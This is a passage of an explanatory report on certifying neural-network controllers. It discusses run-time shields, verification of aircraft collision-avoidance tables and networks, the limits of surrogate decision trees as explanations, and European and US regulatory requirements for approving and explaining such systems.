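Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated systems, again with 1,000 runs of 5,000 decisions each. In seven of them, including a satellite and a data-centre cooling system, the network never failed and the shield never acted. The table shows the other eight. Its last two columns give the average number of steps the system took to reach a steady state.

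| System | Failures of the network alone | Shield interventions | Extra running time | Steps to settle, network with shield | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum, 23-degree limit | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 64 | 8.7% | 375.3 | 643.5 |
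| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 8 | 3.2% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

With the shield in place, none of these failures occurred, and the median overhead across the 15 systems was about 5%. The program alone would also have been safe, but it settled more slowly in all 15 systems and took almost three times as long in cart-pole. Keeping the network gives the designers its speed along with a proof of safety, which is a better reason to keep it than any in the transfer argument.

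In the quadcopter and the small platoon, one correction was usually enough to prevent a failure. In the larger platoon, the network often chose another unsafe action right after a correction, so the program had to intervene repeatedly until the cars reached a state the network could handle. The oscillator needed about 250 interventions for every failure. Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of these prevented a decision that was actually unsafe. They attribute the rest to the penalty for unsafe states in step 2, which became so influential in this system that the program matched the network less closely. Under this design, a poor match therefore reduces performance instead of causing a false approval.

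### What the guarantee depends on

The shield's guarantee depends on the model of the system's motion, not on the network. The solver uses this model to find the region, and the shield uses it for every prediction. Zhu and colleagues simplified the pendulum's equations into polynomials and assumed that the state changes at a constant rate within each time step. They note that this second simplification can be inaccurate when the motion is strongly non-linear. The method can allow for disturbances such as a curve in the road, provided the engineers know how large they can get.

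If the model is wrong, the proof doesn't apply to the real system. On a wet road, the braking shield would still use the dry-road region, and at 20 m/s the vehicle would hit the obstacle just as hard as it would without a shield.

Engineers can build a new shield fairly quickly, but only if they know what has changed. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, a newly trained, larger network failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. They gave the solver the new mass and built a new program and region for the network in under ten minutes, whereas networks of this size took at least 25 minutes to train. The new shield intervened 8,748 times and prevented every failure.

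The shield also depends on correct sensing. In their design, the shield and the network receive the same observation. If that observation comes from the camera that overestimates distances in fog, the shield acts too late and the vehicle still hits the obstacle. A shield that used the radar would stop the vehicle in time, so a separate sensor may improve safety more than a closer copy of the network would.

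The region is also harder for a reviewer to read than the program. The pendulum program is one short line, but its region is defined by a polynomial with up to 15 terms, some of them fourth powers. With the same limit on powers, the polynomial for the 18-variable oscillator could have 7,315 terms. The region determines when the network is in control, so it is as much a part of what reviewers approve as the program is, but they have to rely on the solver for it.

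Inside the region, the network can do anything that keeps the system there. The braking shield would let it brake sharply with 90 metres to spare, or stop the vehicle in the middle of an empty road. An approval of the combined system covers only the requirement that the region expresses, not comfort, fuel use or whether the vehicle reaches its destination. Adding requirements may not be simple. If another vehicle is following closely, braking is no longer always safe, so the engineers need a different program and region.

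### Shields in 2026

A shield can also be computed from a model of the environment instead of a distilled program. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a toolkit that takes such a model and a safety property and calculates the risk of every action in every state. It then blocks any action whose risk exceeds a limit, such as 0.01 or 0.001. The toolkit can do this throughout training, so the network learns its task without ever taking a blocked action. In one demonstration, an agent must reach a goal on slippery ground without sliding into lava, and the limit determines how far it stays from the lava.

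*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reduces the shield's role by verifying the network first. Where the verifier proves the network's actions safe, they go ahead unchanged, and the shield can act only in the remaining states. The simulated tests had no safety violations and few overrides. How often the shield acted depended partly on the share of states proved safe, but also on how often the robot entered the unproved states and what it tried to do there. Indoor navigation could therefore have a smaller proved share than outdoor navigation and still need fewer overrides. Fidelity figures are hard to interpret because they also depend on the state distribution, but here that dependence affects only the number of overrides.

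*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) argues against using a shield when the same obstacle keeps appearing. A shield has to correct the controller at every encounter, while the proposed method repairs the controlled system and its safety certificate once for each new obstacle. Each test configuration had 200 runs, during which the shield intervened between 241 and 1,354 times. In one of the harder configurations, the shielded system succeeded in 97% of runs and took 573 seconds in total, while the repaired system succeeded in every run and took 96 seconds, including the repair. Designers should probably fix the controller if its shield keeps correcting the same mistake.

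### Aircraft collision avoidance, where the table came first

In aircraft collision avoidance, the explicit controller existed before the network. The ACAS X family of systems, developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives instructions called advisories when two aircraft come too close. ACAS Xa, for large passenger aircraft, tells the pilot to climb or descend, or not to. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns.

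The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process. They calculated in advance a score for every advisory at each combination of distance, angle, speed and other variables, sampled at fixed intervals, and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current encounter and issues the advisory with the best score. The table is too large for a person to read in full, as they could a small decision tree, but every entry is explicit and software can check them one by one.

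*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the original scores at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after the designers thinned out the table for horizontal ACAS Xu advisories by a factor of about 180, it exceeds 2 GB, and a current flight management computer has only 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore proposed training small networks to copy the table, which serves as the reference.

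### Checking the table against proven safe regions

Treating the table as the reference makes sense only if the table is good. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked a development version of the ACAS Xa table. For each advisory, they worked out the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will avoid a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. They proved these safe regions correct with a theorem prover. The proof assumes that the sensors are perfect, the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn, and the pilot responds within a set delay.

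Each region is a formula, so checking a table entry takes only arithmetic, not a simulation of the rest of the flight. Jeannin and colleagues could therefore compare all 648,591,384,375 combinations in the table with the regions. With a pilot delay of three seconds, either the table's advisory was provably safe or no advisory was in 97.7% of combinations. In the remaining 2.3%, about 15 billion cases, the table gave an advisory that wasn't provably safe even though another was.

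In one such case, the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and an intruder 1,200 feet above is descending at the same rate. Without advice, they would pass through each other's altitude well before they were close horizontally. The table advises the pilot not to climb, which levels the aircraft off and puts it on course to collide with the intruder about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to a poor estimate of horizontal timing, and the developers began improving that part of the system.

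Many of the 15 billion cases are probably false alarms. The analysis assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory indefinitely, but ACAS X can change it every second. The comparison also covers only the table's entries. The system interpolates the scores between them, and Jeannin and colleagues show that this can make an advisory the best choice in the middle of a cell even though it isn't the best at any corner.

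They proposed several ways to use the regions in the finished system. One was to check each advisory in flight and replace it if it fell outside its safe region. This would shield the table itself. If engineers instead assume the table is correct, whatever they build around it has to reproduce any faults in the table.

### Checking the networks

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five widely used ACAS Xu networks with the tables they imitate. The networks matched the tables in 92.3% to 98.5% of states where the table entry is that no action is necessary, but in only 57.4% to 70.0% of states where the entry is a turn. States without a conflict make up a large part of the table, so an overall percentage hides most of the disagreement about turns.

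Early checks on such networks covered single decisions, such as whether the network orders a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network can pass these checks and still fail over a whole encounter. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to see whether 45 prototype networks could lead to them. They made every assumption in the networks' favour, with perfect sensors, instant responses and an intruder that only flies straight, and still found encounters that ended in a collision.

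Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built two simplified, open-source systems modelled on ACAS X. In the vertical system, nine networks took up 103 KB instead of the lookup table's 1.22 GB, and gave the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. They divided the possible encounters into 653,600 cells, used a verifier to find every advisory the networks could give in each cell, and traced the consequences second by second. This proved that the networks could not lead to a near collision, even though they sometimes disagreed with the table, as long as the aircraft accelerated within stated limits and the intruder flew level.

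The proof was sensitive to its assumptions, though. For the horizontal system, which matched its table 97.9% of the time, Julian and Kochenderfer proved safety against an intruder slightly slower than the pilot's own aircraft, but not against one of equal speed. The proof also failed when position estimates could be wrong by up to 5% of the distance.

Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) tested single advisories more strictly in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*. They used safe regions that account for later changes of advisory, which removes one source of false alarms in the table comparison. They ran 42,032 verifier queries on a simplified vertical system. In 3,957 of them, the verifier found a state where the network's advisory couldn't be guaranteed safe even with later corrections, although another advisory could.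 The network's advisory in these cases was most often to take no action.

Boniol and colleagues also found a failure of transfer in the opposite direction. Earlier researchers had proposed ten properties for ACAS Xu and verified them on some of the networks, but four of the ten fail on at least one of the five tables that the networks imitate. Reading those proofs as evidence about the table would have been a mistake, and it isn't obvious whether the table or the list of properties needs correcting.

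### Storing the cases the network gets wrong

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, keep the networks but let the table overrule them where they differ. Their hybrid identifies those places before the flight:

1. Divide the encounters into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries.
2. Use a verifier to find every advisory the network could give anywhere in a box. The box passes if the table gives each of those advisories at one of the corners.
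3. Store the table's entries for every box that doesn't pass. This store is called the safety net.
4. In flight, check whether the current encounter lies in a stored box. If it does, use the table's entry, and otherwise use the network.

The aircraft never has to run the whole table beside the network, since running both would defeat the purpose of compressing the table. The combined system follows the table everywhere, apart from the choice between neighbouring corners, so the network saves memory but doesn't improve the decisions. In the pendulum shield, the network does improve performance, but the proof covers only one requirement.

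Damour and colleagues tried this for two aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed speeds, which gave 304,000 boxes. A fast, approximate verifier settled many of them, and exact solvers then needed two days or more for the rest. The networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time. The networks took up 122 MB and the safety net 162 KB in one version, compared with 218 MB and 39 KB in another version with a different network shape. A network that matches the table badly would be just as safe but need a larger safety net, so fidelity here affects storage and not the validity of the approval.

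Later work has made the idea easier to inspect and reproduce. In *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024) combined a safety net with a viewer that plots the networks' advisories across any two inputs, since people still inspect such systems by hand during certification. In their 2026 study, Christensen and colleagues released the first open-source safety nets for the simplified horizontal and vertical systems. They compared networks of many shapes and found that three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 nodes worked best. These networks reproduced at least 97% of the table entries, and the safety nets stored the rest. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the horizontal table and more than ten times smaller than the vertical one.

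This newer version checks the network at every table entry, about 2.2 million for the horizontal system and 36.5 million for the vertical one. The engineers trained the networks on the same entries. Testing on training data is valid here, though it normally isn't, because the networks only have to memorise the table and the check covers all of it. The guarantee applies only to the entries, while the method of Damour and colleagues also covers the states between them. The weaker guarantee is enough if the aircraft's software rounds each measured state to the nearest entry before passing it to the network. If the software passes on the exact measurements, almost every state in flight falls between the checked entries.

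As of August 2026, these hybrids are research prototypes. The full ACAS X specifications cover state spaces up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified tables, and the European aviation regulator is still revising its guidance on learned components.

### An exact copy small enough to fly

An alternative to the hybrid needs no network. Boniol and colleagues compressed each ACAS Xu table into a binary decision diagram, which is like a decision tree with yes-or-no tests except that identical branches are stored only once. Neighbouring encounters usually have the same advisory, so many branches are identical. Each 944 MB table shrank to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, and the program generated from the diagrams gave the table's advisory for every entry. They estimate that networks with a safety net would need at least 65 MB per table. On a desktop computer, the program took 0.45 microseconds per decision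 on average, compared with 1.58 for the networks.

The diagrams save space partly by storing only the best advisory and omitting the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to handle several intruders at once. The program is also about 1.5 million lines long, too long to review by reading. For encounters with a single intruder, however, it is hard to see what the networks still offer. An exact copy of the approved table fits into the available memory, so approving the table also covers the running system, with no need for a safety net.

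### Caution, reversals and late alarms

A shield often intervenes unnecessarily because the region that a solver can prove safe is usually smaller than the region that is safe. More flexible formulas can describe a larger region but take longer to evaluate. When Zhu and colleagues raised the highest power in the formula from four to eight, interventions on the pendulum fell by 24% and the overhead rose by only one percentage point. For the self-driving car, interventions fell by 4%, while the overhead rose from 7% to 27%.

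Too much caution in a collision avoidance system also adds to pilots' workload. The current system often raises false alarms, and reducing them is one reason for replacing it. Julian and Kochenderfer had to change the table and retrain the networks before they could prove their horizontal system safe under looser assumptions about turning, and the new networks issued alerts more often.

Switching between controllers causes its own problems. The pendulum shield's proof holds no matter how often control switches, but a motor that receives commands from two controllers in turn may wear out or shake the passengers. The network also ends up in states it would never have reached alone and may handle them badly, as in the larger platoon.

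Reversing an advisory can be dangerous when a person has to carry it out. When Julian and Kochenderfer repeated their vertical analysis with a pilot who responds three seconds late, many near collisions became reachable. If the intruder is just above, the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. Once the pilot has climbed above the intruder, the network may reverse its advice. The pilot's actions can keep lagging behind the advisories in this way until the aircraft are too close. Adding a rule that blocks a second reversal restored the proof. A fallback that switches between a network and a table could produce the same kind of reversal, so its engineers would need to check whole encounters with realistic delays, even if every advisory matches the table.

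Some designers might prefer an alarm that sounds when the two controllers disagree, so that a person can decide. At 15 m/s, the braking tree and the network start to disagree 40 metres from the obstacle. The network brakes at 20 metres, and the vehicle hits the obstacle 3.3 seconds after the alarm. A driver who takes three seconds to respond has 0.3 seconds left, and the brakes are already on. Pilots may have little more time. In one case that Jeannin and colleagues found, the aircraft were about seven seconds from horizontal conflict, and in their model a pilot can take up to five seconds to begin following an ordinary advisory. A pilot who first had to work out whether the table or the network was right would almost certainly be too late.

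Most such alarms would also be false. In Farooq and Iqbal's drone study, the five trees and networks disagreed roughly 21 times per run in total, but only one run in 500 ended in a collision. An operator would hear more than 10,000 alarms for every run with a collision and would soon ignore them. At these speeds the fallback has to be automatic. The disagreements are still worth recording, because engineers can replay them after the run to see which controller was right.

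## What reviewers read and what an approval names

Approving a network through a copy depends on people reading the copy, whereas a shield works at run time whether or not anyone understands it. A tree that follows its network closely can be too long to read. One of the drone trees has about 1,800 tests, so a team of five has about 9,000. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each test would need 25 hours to go through them once, without working out how they interact. Kohler and colleagues cite Lipton's argument that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network. Reviewers of large trees will probably read, and therefore approve, only an excerpt or summary of the tree.

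### Excerpts and summaries

A decision tree can sometimes be shortened without changing its decisions. The full cart-pole tree in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contains two tests that lead to the same action whatever the answer, so deleting them is safe. The pruning in Trustee, the fault-finding tool for network traffic, is riskier because it removes the branches for rare cases, which in a vehicle could be the emergencies.

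The fidelity figure in the file usually belongs to the full tree, not to the part reviewers read. If the tree disagrees with the network in 2% of tested states, and a summary disagrees with the tree in 5%, the summary could disagree with the network in 3% to 7% of states. Engineers can find the actual figure by comparing the summary with the network directly, but only if the summary gives an action for every tested state. A summary such as "The vehicle brakes earlier at higher speeds" doesn't specify when the vehicle brakes. It is broadly true of the braking tree and the braking network, but it would also be true of a controller that always brakes too late.

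User studies are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues measure interpretability without people, by recording how long a policy takes to compute an action and how much memory it needs. These measures are reasonable for comparing the size of policies that will themselves be deployed. But a tree that lost half its branches would score better on both, even if it no longer resembled the network.

### Predicting what a controller will do

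People read small trees more easily than networks. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), participants tried to predict what a driving controller would do when it was shown as a decision tree, a paragraph of text or a neural network. They predicted an acceleration and a lane change three times for each format. The tree and the paragraph were easier to simulate and quicker to check, and participants rated both as more interpretable than the network (p < 0.001).

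Background about the driving situation sped up people reading the network but slightly slowed those reading the tree or the paragraph. The study also compared two road layouts. Participants did worse in later trials, possibly because they were tired. If answering a few dozen questions can tire people, they seem unlikely to read thousands of tests carefully.

The 2019 cart-pole study shows how hard it is to make a fair comparison. The researchers had planned to show participants the actual network, drawn as a decision aid, but it was "exceptionally complicated" even without a hidden layer, so they used a simpler network instead. The pilot study in *LIMEtree* (2020) replaced six separate explanations of an image classifier with a surrogate tree of depth three, which has at most eight leaves, and the researchers found the results promising. Neither study provides much evidence about how people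 would cope with a tree 15 levels deep.

*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) compares trees with text explanations by asking participants to predict an agent's behaviour in two phases of four questions each. Participants state their confidence in each answer on a scale from 0.2 to 1. A correct answer adds its confidence to the phase total, a wrong one subtracts it, and the score is the second total minus the first. Three right answers and one wrong one, all given with full confidence, make a phase total of 2. If the confidence in the wrong answer were only 0.2, the total would be 2.8. This score would suit reviewers well because it penalises confident errors, and a reviewer who is wrong but certain is more dangerous than one who asks for another test.

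This leaves open whether people who read a surrogate can predict the original policy. In the *ReShap* study, 50 participants saw states from the game MsPacman and a decision tree, and had to infer the tree's action. The researchers recorded their accuracy and response times and, after four trials, asked them to rate their trust in the surrogate from 1 to 5. The researchers had chosen this tree partly because it played better than the network.

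The correct answer in each trial was the tree's action, so a participant could get every answer right and give the tree full marks for trust without learning what the network would do. To support an approval that covers the network, the experimenters would have to score the answers against the network's actions. Someone who reads the tree perfectly can predict the network's actions only as often as the tree and the network agree in those states.

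### Noticing a bad explanation

Reviewers might be able to spot a wrong explanation by looking at it. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) tested this in a randomised trial in which people made judgements about images with the help of a neural network. Some participants also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network. Some maps accurately explained a good model, some came from a model trained on misleading correlations, and some were random.

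Neither the accurate nor the faulty maps significantly changed people's accuracy, their trust in the predictions or their understanding of the model. The trial therefore doesn't support the idea that reviewers will notice a poor explanation just by looking at it. It can't rule out a small effect, though, and errors may be easier to spot in a tree than in a highlighted image because a tree is more definite.

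People sometimes react to fidelity. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), 327 participants saw different combinations of classifiers and explanations. When the classifier was moderately accurate, low-fidelity explanations reduced trust and high-fidelity ones did not. The effect depended on the classifier's accuracy, so trust was not a reliable gauge of fidelity. Giving reviewers a number, such as "this tree matches the network in 97.9% of decisions", is a different experimental treatment. People might ignore the number or read it as a 97.9% chance that the network is safe. Experimenters could find out by showing reviewers the same tree with different figures and recording which networks they approve.

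The reviewers' task is even harder if the applicant chooses the surrogate, because an applicant can produce one that makes a badly behaved model look good.

### European aviation guidance

Regulators could avoid some of these problems by requiring evidence about the deployed model itself. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in its machine learning guidance (concept paper Issue 02, March 2024). EASA distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which is the version converted to run on the target computer. Applicants should test the trained model against its requirements and check that it remains stable under small fluctuations in the input. They should also check that it handles adverse conditions, such as fog, and inputs outside its intended range. They then repeat these checks on the inference model.

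Between the two rounds of checks, applicants have to show that the conversion hasn't harmed the properties they wanted to preserve. They can do this by running the same tests and getting the same results, or by using formal methods. Much as engineers trust a compiler, EASA accepts a transfer argument for a step designed to preserve behaviour, but it still asks for tests of the result.

A distilled tree is neither the trained model nor the inference model, so a proof about the tree alone wouldn't meet these objectives. The tree could still serve as an explanation. EASA wants applicants to document their explanation methods and to state whether each explanation covers the whole model or a single output. Its examples for single outputs include local approximation. But it treats evidence of the model's performance as a prerequisite for explanation, which it considers impractical without that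 evidence. EASA also intends explanations to support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour, which is what a clean tree is worst at showing.

The concept paper allows evidence from a second model in one case. When applicants use unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels, they may build a supervised model that mirrors the first and use it to help meet some of the objectives. EASA initially limits its guidance on unsupervised learning to components with a low assurance level. An applicant with a distilled tree might cite this as a precedent, though not a strong one, because controlling a vehicle or an aircraft would usually require a higher level.

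The concept paper's rules on "surrogates" are mostly about surrogate models, not surrogate explanations. In aviation, a surrogate model is usually a fast substitute for a slow physics simulation, and engineers use the substitute's results. EASA applies all its ordinary objectives to the substitute, and also requires applicants to record how accurate the reference model is and deal with the extra uncertainty. Engineers therefore have to verify the model whose output they use.

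Most controllers in this field come from reinforcement learning, which EASA began to cover only recently. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, with comments due by 12 August. EASA had published a separate proposal for detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to EASA's summary, it responds to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal. Both were still proposals in September 2026, when EASA (2026) reported on its work to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

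That report also includes the principle that an AI-based tool needs qualification, a formal demonstration that it can be relied on, if people use its output for safety without independently verifying it. The tool may not need qualification if someone independently verifies everything it produces. By the same reasoning, a program that extracts trees would need qualification if reviewers used its trees in place of tests on the network.

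### The EU AI Act

Article 11 of the AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's version, its general logic, the main design choices and signed test reports. A surrogate tree could help describe the general logic but couldn't replace the test reports, which have to concern the system that the provider puts on the market. The Act sets no standard for how closely a description of the general logic must match the system, so a provider could file a tree with poor fidelity and argue that it meets this part of the requirement. Article 13 also requires that users be able to interpret the system's output, without prescribing a method.

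Article 86 lets people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in an individual decision and of the decision's main elements. A surrogate that would have decided differently can't explain the decision. The article doesn't settle whether a surrogate that would have reached the same decision from different inputs can explain it, though an explanation that names the wrong inputs would hardly be meaningful.

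The right in Article 86 also doesn't cover critical infrastructure, so a power-grid controller falls outside it. The high-risk list includes credit scoring but makes an exception for fraud detection, so customers of the European bank with a weekly surrogate tree couldn't use Article 86 to challenge a blocked payment. In aviation, the Act's requirements apply indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so for fully automated credit decisions, data protection law comes first.

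### Explaining a refused contract

The EU Court of Justice interpreted that law in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Yet the score it sent her indicated very good credit. The court in Vienna that referred the case saw clear signs that the company's account didn't match the facts.

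The Court of Justice held that the person assessed had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the actual assessment differed from the one the company had described, the company had to explain the difference. It could not simply hand over a complex formula or list every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. According to the court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation has to let the person understand and challenge the decision.

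The judges didn't consider surrogate models, but a company that explains a network's decision by describing a tree is not describing the procedure it applied. A simplified account could still be acceptable if it is true of the network in that customer's case. The judges suggested telling the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which needs no surrogate. Suppose a tree indicates that another €200 of monthly income would have been enough for acceptance. The company can enter the higher income into the network and check whether the result changes. If it doesn't, the tree's explanation is false for this customer, even if the tree's average fidelity is high.

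Secrecy isn't a sufficient reason to offer a surrogate instead. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

American lenders have a similar duty to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, took the position that a lender using AI may not choose reasons from a standard checklist if they don't accurately describe the refusal. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), the lender must disclose the factors "actually considered or scored", even if they would surprise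 the applicant.

Suppose a lender's network uses income but not length of employment, and the two are correlated. A surrogate tree might predict most refusals from length of employment. A notice based on the tree would then give the applicant a reason that the network couldn't have used, and the applicant might needlessly wait two years before applying again. Regulation B doesn't prescribe one method of finding the reasons, so it doesn't rule out a surrogate in principle. In an earlier circular, 2022-03, the regulator pointed out that explanations produced after the fact only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

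Steptoe's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance on Immigrant Fair Lending* (2026) reports that the regulator withdrew many of its guidance documents on this law in May 2025, so a lender should check that a circular is still in force before relying on it. The duty to give reasons doesn't depend on the circulars, because it comes from the Act and the regulation. Changes to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, but those listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concern discrimination, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not the reasons for a refusal.

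### When the network changes

A network can change after its approval while the surrogate in the file stays the same. EASA's concept paper, the most detailed on this point, rules out systems that keep learning in service and sets out which objectives apply again after other changes.

| Change to an approved model | Training and its verification | Checks on the inference model |
|---|---|---|
| Same function at another airport | Mostly repeated | Repeated |
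| New function | Repeated in full | Repeated |
| Newer version of the training software | Repeated in full, with the existing data | Repeated |
| New computer, same trained model | Earlier evidence still counts | Repeated |
| Retraining for a new or related task | Repeated in full | Repeated |

Even a move to a new computer requires new checks on the model that will run there. Retraining a network for its existing task changes its weights, so by the same logic it needs new evidence, which a tree distilled from the old weights can't provide.

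The AI Act is less strict. A provider needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Some changes don't count as substantial if the provider describes them in advance, including changes to a system that continues to learn. Routine retraining may therefore need no new assessment, even if it makes the surrogate in the technical file obsolete.

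The credit rules concern individual decisions. They don't require anyone to approve a model again after retraining, but each explanation has to match the version that made the decision. A lender that overwrites the old network can no longer check whether a different income would have changed the decision. The fraud detector's weekly tree can also be out of date. If the bank retrained the ensemble on a Wednesday and refitted the tree the following Sunday, its audit file would describe a retired model for four days.

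### What an approval record would have to state

None of these rules prescribes a record for approving a network through a surrogate. The contents suggested here are inferred from evidence on how surrogates fail and from what the rules require of deployed models. The braking vehicle example, with its two-unit network and one-test tree, shows how engineers might fill in the record.

| Entry | What it should state | Braking vehicle |
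|---|---|---|
| Network version | Exact weights, inputs, conversion steps and target computer | The two-unit network, with frozen weights |
| Surrogate version | Extraction method, training data, inputs, and the part that reviewers read | The one-test tree, read in full |
| Tested states | Range, sampling method, environment, and which model was in control | Even grid from 0 to 20 m/s and 0 to 100 metres, dry road, no complete runs |
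| Fidelity by region | Agreement for each region and action, direction of the disagreements, and their number per run | 87.5% overall, between 50% and 100% by region or action |
| Properties covered | Each property, with the evidence that the network has it | Never brakes more than 40 metres from the obstacle |
| Conditions that void the approval | Changes to the models, the sensors or the environment, and how operators will detect them | New weights, a new sensor, speeds above 20 m/s, a wet road |

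The entry for the network has to identify one specific file, for example by a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. A product name isn't enough, because it usually stays the same after retraining. The entry for the surrogate also has to identify one specific file, because two extractions from the same network can produce different trees.

Fidelity by region is the entry that a single percentage hides. The figures for the braking example follow from the areas in which the tree and the network disagree:

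| Tested states | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 m/s | 90% |
| 5 to 10 m/s | 95% |
| 10 to 15 m/s | 75% |
| 15 to 20 m/s | 90% |
| All states where the tree brakes | 50% |
| All states where the tree carries on | 100% |

When the tree brakes, the network brakes only half the time. A reviewer who saw this would probably stop relying on the tree as evidence of safe braking, although the overall fidelity of 87.5% may have looked acceptable. With more inputs, engineers could report fidelity for pairs of inputs, such as speed and road grip. EASA already asks applicants to cover all pairs of operating parameters when they evaluate a model's performance.

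The direction of the disagreements between the tree and the network determines which properties the record can list as passed. The 40-metre limit on early braking carries over from the tree to the network, but braking in time does not. The record would have to list braking in time as failed, and nobody should approve the vehicle based on the early-braking limit alone.

Conditions that void the approval are useful only if someone notices when they occur. A speedometer is enough to enforce a speed limit of 20 m/s, but a limit to dry roads requires a grip measurement or an attentive driver. EASA wants systems to monitor whether their inputs stay within the approved range and whether the input distribution has shifted. Engineers could also log the surrogate's action beside the network's and compare the disagreement rate with the one in the record. If the rate rises well above the recorded one,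 the approval should lapse until they find out why.
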